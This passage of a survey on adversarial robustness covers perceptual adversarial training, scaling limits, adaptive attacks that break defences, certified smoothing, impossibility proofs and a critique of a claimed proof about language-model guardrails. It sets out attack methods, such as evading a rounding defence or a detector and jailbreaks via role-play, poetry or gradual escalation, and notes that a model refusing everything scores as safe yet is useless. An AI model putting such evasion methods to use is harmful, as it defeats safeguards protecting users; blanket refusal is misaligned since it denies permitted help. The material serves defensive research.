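| Against ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

PAT resisted all five attacks on 32.5% of pictures, though it was trained on none of those attacks. The ℓ2 network is slightly better against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG changes, but PAT is better against moved pixels and recolouring, where the ℓ2 network is weakest. An attacker who can choose will use the attack the network resists least, so these are the right attacks to improve against.

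The results on CIFAR-10 are less clear-cut. Training on the worst of four known attacks at each step gave 21.4% accuracy against all four together and 84.0% on ordinary pictures. One version of PAT did about as well, with 21.9% and 82.4%, in a quarter of the training time and without training on any of the attacks. Another version reached 27.8% against the four attacks, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 71.6%.

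PAT is far from its aim, as the last column of the table shows. LPA searches the set that PAT trains against, and it reduces the PAT network's accuracy to 2.4% on ImageNet and at most 9.8% on CIFAR-10. A small perceptual change can therefore still mislead the network on nearly every picture. PAT makes the familiar attacks less effective, but an attacker who knows about LPIPS can get round it.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested PAT on their own attacks, also with 100 ImageNet classes. PAT scored 26.2%, or 29.5% with an added penalty on variation in the network's later layers. The best network trained on a single ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit scored 22.6%. PAT's improvement over that network is much smaller than the increase from 12.3% to 32.5%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because improving a defence's weakest point raises an average less than a worst-case score.

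*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) describes training networks against ℓ∞ changes only, then testing them on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and ordinary image corruptions, because deployed systems meet changes their developers did not know about. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews attempts to build one network for diverse threats and judges the gains limited. It reports that new loss functions add little to plain adversarial training, and that larger networks or groups of networks need too much computation for practical use.

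### How far data and computing power can go

Progress on a single limit has been steadier. For ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The highest accuracy on the RobustBench ranking was 65.9% in late 2020 and 75.3% in July 2026. Bunzel notes that the newest network on the ranking dates from 2024, so efforts to beat this record have slowed or moved elsewhere.

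Much of the gain came from larger networks and from training images produced by generative models. Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this can continue. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images, and E the loss that remains however large both become. The fitted exponents imply that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the network about 3.0 times larger and the data set about 3.3 times larger.

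A network with 79 million parameters, designed according to this advice, beat the previous record network, which had 267 million, by about one point with the same amount of training computation. Earlier record holders had used networks too large for their data. The largest run, on 500 million images, reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% on ordinary pictures, a record at the time.

The formula also predicts a ceiling of about 90% accuracy under attack. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times more than the record run. A cluster of 25,000 graphics processors of the 2024 generation would need some 3,000 years to perform them. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates over so many orders of magnitude, but even if it is far off, the computation would be impractical, so further progress depends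 on better training methods or network designs.

To find out where the ceiling comes from, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network. The three people got about 64% right on average. If they had labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%. Some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels. The team counted 727 as invalid, and in 39% of these the attack had produced what most people see as an object of the wrong class.

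Bartoldson and colleagues take the match between the two 90% figures as support for both. The match is suggestive, but the human figure comes from only three colleagues, and the attack targeted the network, not the people. The invalid pictures account for the ceiling but not for the network's distance from it. Without them, the network's score rises to 79.5% and the people's to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

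Seventeen points is still a large improvement since *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which described models whose accuracy an attacker could reduce to random guessing. The improvement applies to one perturbation limit and one dataset of small images.

### Why defences look stronger than they are

AutoAttack has broken many defences that had seemed to work. In the late 2020 ranking, four of the defences published in 2019 and 2020, two of them at leading conferences, kept between 0% and 1.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as a network with no defence. Their designers had tested them with attacks that failed for reasons unrelated to robustness.

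For example, suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before classifying a picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero, the standard search has no direction to follow, and the defence appears excellent. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and apply it when checking the result. Moving a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 then changes the classifier's input from 0.5 to 0.6, which is five times the attacker's original change.

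An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. For instance, an attacker facing a detector can add the detector's alarm to the loss, then search for pictures that mislead the classifier without setting off the alarm. Carlini and Wagner, and later Tramèr and colleagues, used adaptive attacks to break many defences. Adversarial training already includes part of this testing, because its inner problem is an attack on the current network. This helps to explain why the method has lasted.

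Adaptive testing takes a lot of skilled work, and no ranking can standardise it, so RobustBench accepts only the kinds of defence that a fixed attack can measure fairly. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, warns that designers may still tune their defences to AutoAttack. It invites others to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags that a score may be too high.

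Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that even small perturbations of images remain a largely unsolved problem after a decade of work, and that the field has moved on to language models, where progress is harder to achieve and to measure. With image classifiers, there is a correct label and a limit on the size of the perturbation, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the output is "harmful", which has no formal definition, and the attacker may type anything.

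This makes defences harder to evaluate. Researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether an output is harmful. A defence that filters outputs with a model much like the judge can score almost perfectly while letting through whatever the judge misses. A model that refuses every request also scores as safe but is useless, so tests have to measure helpfulness too. Companies change their models without notice, which can make results impossible to repeat. Rando and colleagues also report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated searches do, so developers cannot run the strongest attacks inside the training loop.

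Their view that another decade may bring no meaningful progress is more a warning than a finding, and the rise from 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10 shows that progress is possible on a well-defined problem. But their diagnosis agrees with the results on unforeseen attacks. Developers adversarially train language models on attacks that have already succeeded, which is the situation Kaufmann and colleagues test, and nobody has found a set S for text that developers could use to predict the next attacks.

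In the NIST taxonomy, LPA and the attacks in Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark are white-box evasion attacks (NISTAML.022), and adversarial training is a mitigation for that class.

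## Guarantees for defences and proofs of their limits

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger attack might lower it. Some researchers therefore look for certificates, which are proofs that no change within a stated set can alter a given prediction. Others have tried to prove that certain defences can never work. So far, certificates cover small perturbations and a few simple transformations, and most impossibility proofs depend on assumptions that real data or systems may not meet.

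### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any classifier f into a new classifier g with a robustness guarantee. The new classifier labels an image x with f's most common prediction over many noisy copies of x. The noise added to each feature is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

Suppose f gives its most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change g's answer:

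R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula works because a perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by a small distance, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues worked out which f would lose the most from such a move. It is a classifier with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation δ, and for it the probability of the original label falls to

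Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of size 0.3 can lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.75 at worst, and one of size 0.64 can lower it to 0.5, where the label can change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about f, because for every larger perturbation, some classifier with the same two probabilities would give a different label.

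Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 more copies and calculate a lower bound for that label's probability, with 99.9% confidence.
3. If the bound is above one half, take p_B as one minus the bound and compute R. Otherwise give no answer.

The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies to g, not f, and a certified label can still be incorrect.

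Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet pictures and counted the test pictures that g both labelled correctly and certified.

| Certified ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Correct and certified | Correct, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image, so accuracy falls. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Labelling an image without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, because 100 noisy copies were usually enough.

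Formal verification, by contrast, analyses the network itself. Exact methods determine whether any perturbation within a limit changes the label. Conservative methods either prove that none does or give no answer. Many conservative methods go through the network layer by layer, tracking a range of possible values for each number. Suppose a pixel value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks the two ranges separately allows any value from −0.2 to 0.2. According to Cohen and colleagues, by 2019 exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 neuron outputs, and no method of either type had scaled to ImageNet. Smoothing had, because it treats the network as a black box.

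### Why a small radius does not cover a colour change

An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 limits the combined change to all features, so it is not directly comparable to the per-pixel limits in earlier sections. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Brightening every value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √150,528 = 38.8, about 60 times the certified radius. The largest uniform shift the certificate covers is 0.64/√150,528 = 0.0016, less than half of one step on the 0–255 scale. Uniform changes belong to the functional threat model, in which one function changes every feature, and a certificate for them has to use that structure.

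*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) does so by randomising the transformation instead of the pixels. To certify brightness, it makes many copies of the picture, brightens or darkens each as a whole by a random amount, and takes the most common label. The noise now has one dimension instead of 150,528. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and the same probabilities as before, the formula again gives 0.64, but now every pixel may shift by up to that amount at once.

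For brightness and contrast together, they write the transformation as

x → eᵏ(x + b)

where b is the brightness shift and eᵏ the contrast factor. The two interact, because raising the contrast also magnifies the random brightness shifts. Li and colleagues first lower p_A to a value p̃_A that allows for this, raise p_B to a matching p̃_B, and then certify every pair (k, b) that satisfies

√((k/σ)² + (b/(e⁻ᵏτ))²) < ½ (Φ⁻¹(p̃_A) − Φ⁻¹(p̃_B))

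σ and τ are the standard deviations of the random contrast and brightness changes. If both are 0.5, p_A is 0.95, and an attacker adds 0.4 to every pixel and then raises the contrast by 40%, the adjusted p̃_A is 0.93 and p̃_B is at most 0.07. The right side is therefore 1.48. The left side is 1.31, so the label cannot change.

The method works when applying a transformation twice is equivalent to applying it once by a larger amount, as with brightening a picture. The attacker's change then only shifts the defender's random changes. Rotation lacks this property because a computer blends neighbouring pixels each time it turns a picture, so two turns of 15° do not give quite the same picture as one of 30°. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the picture to many closely spaced angles and use ordinary smoothing to certify each version against small pixel changes. They then calculate how much the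 picture can change between one angle and the next. If that change is smaller than the certified radius, say 0.4 against 0.64, every angle in between is safe.

They tested 500 ImageNet pictures. The ordinary network was right on 74.4% of them without an attack.

| Allowed changes | Smoothed classifier, certified | Smoothed classifier, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
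| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation up to 30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Enlarging or shrinking by up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness and contrast, certified accuracy is close to the smoothed classifier's accuracy under real attacks, which is far higher than the ordinary network's. Under rotation attacks, the smoothed classifier is about as accurate as the undefended one, and under scaling attacks it is less accurate, so the defender gives up accuracy to get the proof. Most of the loss probably comes from the pixel noise that the rotation and scaling certificates require.

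The certificates also cover only the transformations in their formulas. A brightness and contrast change has only two adjustable numbers, far fewer than ReColorAdv's colour function. Most of the guarantees do not cover an attacker who combines a permitted change with separate pixel changes. Li and colleagues certified 26.6% of ImageNet pictures against one such combination, with rotations up to 30°, brightness changes up to 20% and extra pixel changes with an ℓ2 norm up to 0.05. Their brightness formula also does not cut values off at black or white, as an image file does, so a picture that has lost detail this way is not strictly covered.

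### Does geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Certificates for larger changes may be hard to obtain because no classifier can resist such changes. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) derives such a limit from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. It treats an image with n features as a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. When n is large, almost all of the cube's volume lies close to any region that fills half of it.

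Choose a class whose label the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. With ten classes, this is true of at least nine. The other labels then fill at least half of the cube, so nearly every point is close to one of them. For a random image from the chosen class, the probability that the classifier mislabels it, or mislabels some point within an ℓ2 distance ε, is at least

1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

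U is the highest density of the class relative to a class spread evenly over the cube. For an evenly spread class, U is 1, and with ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3%. A distance of 1 is tiny compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 388 for an ImageNet picture.

Real image classes are far from evenly spread. Suppose the images in a CIFAR-10 class, which have 3,072 features each, use only half of each feature's range. Then U is at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula gives no information until ε reaches about 26, nearly half the cube's diagonal of 55. Shafahi and colleagues recognised that nobody knows the density of real image classes, so their theorem cannot answer the question in their paper's title, whether adversarial examples are inevitable.

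Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) focused on this gap in their reply, *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They proved that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must concentrate almost entirely in a region whose volume is exponentially small in the number of features. The geometric bound is vacuous for such a class. For example, suppose two classes each lie within 0.4 of a central image, and the two central images are 10 apart. Each class fills far less than one part in 10³⁰⁰⁰ of the CIFAR-10 cube. A classifier that picks the nearer centre is always right and withstands any ℓ2 change below 5 − 0.4 = 4.6.

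Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes can each fill a tiny region and still lie side by side. Pal and colleagues prove that one does exist if the regions are also separated. For data near a set of low-dimensional flat surfaces, they construct a robust classifier whose certified regions follow the shape of the data.

Photographs are concentrated, since random pixel values practically never produce one. Whether their classes are far enough apart depends on the size of the perturbation. People still recognise most photographs after a small perturbation, which suggests that the classes are separate at that scale and that better classifiers are possible. The theorem does not show how to find them, and networks may be hard to train because of limits on data and computing power, not because of geometry.

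### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as classifying it

A defender might give up on labelling altered images correctly and simply reject them. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this seemingly easier task is not much easier. Suppose a classifier can reject inputs, and that for a given image x it gives the right label and, for every input within a distance ε of x, gives either the right label or a rejection. Anyone can turn it into a classifier that never rejects such inputs:

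1. If the detector accepts an input, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.

If an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, every point searched in step 2 is within ε of x, so the detector either labels it correctly or rejects it. The search must also find a point that the detector accepts, since x itself is within reach and is accepted. The new classifier therefore labels the attacker's input correctly. For example, a detector robust to changes of 8/255 implies a classifier robust to changes of 4/255.

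The search in step 2 would take far too long on real images, so the construction does not give a practical classifier, and detectors may still be easier to build than classifiers in practice. Tramèr used it mainly to check other researchers' results. For 11 of 13 published detectors, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built. Those detectors could be a breakthrough, but weak evaluations are a more likely explanation, given how many detectors had already failed against adaptive attacks.

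Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied the broader task of recognising inputs from outside the training distribution. The learner is trained only on ordinary examples and must then handle any outside inputs. Suppose ordinary inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the outside inputs lie between 2 and 3, the best rule accepts everything up to 1. If they all lie between 0.9 and 1, and accepting an outside input is as harmful as rejecting an ordinary one, the best rule rejects that range, including a tenth of the ordinary inputs. The training data are identical in both cases, so no learning method can find the best rule in both.

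Fang and colleagues proved several such impossibility results. They also proved that learning is possible under some conditions, for instance when the two populations do not overlap and the learner's set of possible rules is rich enough. Adversarial examples are hard to detect because they lie so close to ordinary images. Similarly, a defender cannot tell a planted backdoor trigger from a natural feature without further assumptions.

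### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of the NIST taxonomy, has claimed a much broader limit. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in IEEE Security & Privacy 24(3), extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails, the rules and filters meant to keep a language model from answering forbidden requests. In June 2026, NIST announced the result as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

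The argument assumes a policy that divides prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The system takes prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by putting harmless text in front of it. The proof then follows a version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin:

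1. Pick a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt.
2. There are finitely many programs of up to n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x. The program then outputs x.
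4. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, which takes 20 bits to write down, the program has 10,020 bits.
5. If the program ever stopped, it would output x with 10,020 bits, although the checker had confirmed that this takes more than a million. So it never stops, and the checker never confirms any of these true statements.

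Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow. The statements that the checker cannot confirm are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, whereas a guardrail has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden.

A guardrail can enforce a policy perfectly even when the theorem applies. Suppose a company forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and for some of them no checker can prove the statement in step 1. Yet a plain text search blocks every forbidden prompt and lets every other prompt through. The policy would still be a poor one, since people can ask about explosives without using the word.

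Another difficulty with step 3 is that the program can go through the forbidden prompts only if it can tell which prompts are forbidden. As Vassilev wrote the algorithm, this requires a test that classifies every prompt correctly, and such a test would itself be a perfect guardrail.

Vassilev also proves a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length, but this version has an additional flaw. If short programs can output every forbidden prompt, the statement in step 1 is false for each of those prompts. Vassilev counts this case as a success for the theorem because the checker does not confirm the statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker misses. With a length limit, the forbidden prompts also form a finite list, and a guardrail that held the whole list would be perfect. Nobody could store that list, since there are about 10¹⁴³ strings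 of 100 characters made of letters and spaces alone. The obstacle for real systems is therefore practical, and Vassilev also notes that no organisation could test every prompt within the length limit.

Vassilev's informal argument is stronger than the theorem. Policies usually forbid an intention or a meaning, but language is ambiguous. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Attackers exploit this ambiguity with role-play, poetry, pictures made of text characters, or a conversation that escalates gradually. These are good reasons to expect a finite list of rules to miss some attacks, but they are observations about language and current systems, and could in principle stop being true.

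Vassilev stresses that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, so defenders can still make attacks expensive. NIST's announcement lists three measures meant to make a new attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker: teams that constantly search for new adversarial prompts, guardrails that developers update whenever somebody finds one, and systems designed to limit the damage and recover quickly.

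### When a perfect guardrail can exist

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a sounder account of what mathematics rules out. It does not discuss Vassilev's paper, and it considers filters on a model's outputs instead of its prompts. It proves that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A perfect filter is a program that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, and a policy is decidable if some program can determine, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. For example, a ban on certain words is decidable.

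No filter can perfectly enforce a ban on software that does harm when it runs. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P with no outside effects, then deletes the user's files if P finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when P finishes, so a perfect filter could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this. For an undecidable policy like this one, every filter misclassifies infinitely many outputs, and a filter that blocks everything harmful also blocks infinitely many harmless outputs.

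Amer and colleagues are careful about what this leaves possible:

- A model with a limit on the length of its outputs has a finite list of forbidden ones, so a perfect filter exists in principle. It may still be too expensive to build or run. They cite a proof by Ball and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, there need not be an efficient filter even where a perfect one exists.
- The theorem counts texts and does not measure how often errors occur. For any model and policy, some filter blocks everything forbidden and very rarely blocks a permitted output in ordinary use. It passes the permitted texts from a finite list that covers nearly everything the model actually writes, and blocks the rest. For an undecidable policy, though, no general method can construct such filters.
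- A low average error gives little protection against somebody who searches for the exceptions. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, a fifth of attacks succeed and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $20 per use, however rare errors are otherwise.

It can be easier to control what a program does than to judge its text. A monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a fixed list of harmful actions if it sees every action and can stop it. For example, it can block a file deletion when the program attempts it, without having to predict the attempt. This supports the NIST taxonomy's advice to design systems on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey an attacker. This approach does not help when the text itself is harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, because the monitor then has to judge the text before a person reads it.

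For policies that depend on meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "the system must never produce this" with a tolerated error rate for a stated use and attacker. The certificates of Cohen and colleagues already have this form, with a fixed set of changes to the input and a 0.1% chance of error. No comparable certificate covers jailbreaks, because the set of prompts it would have to cover is not defined.

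In the NIST taxonomy, randomised smoothing and formal verification are mitigations for evasion attacks (NISTAML.022), and guardrails are a mitigation for direct prompting attacks (NISTAML.018).
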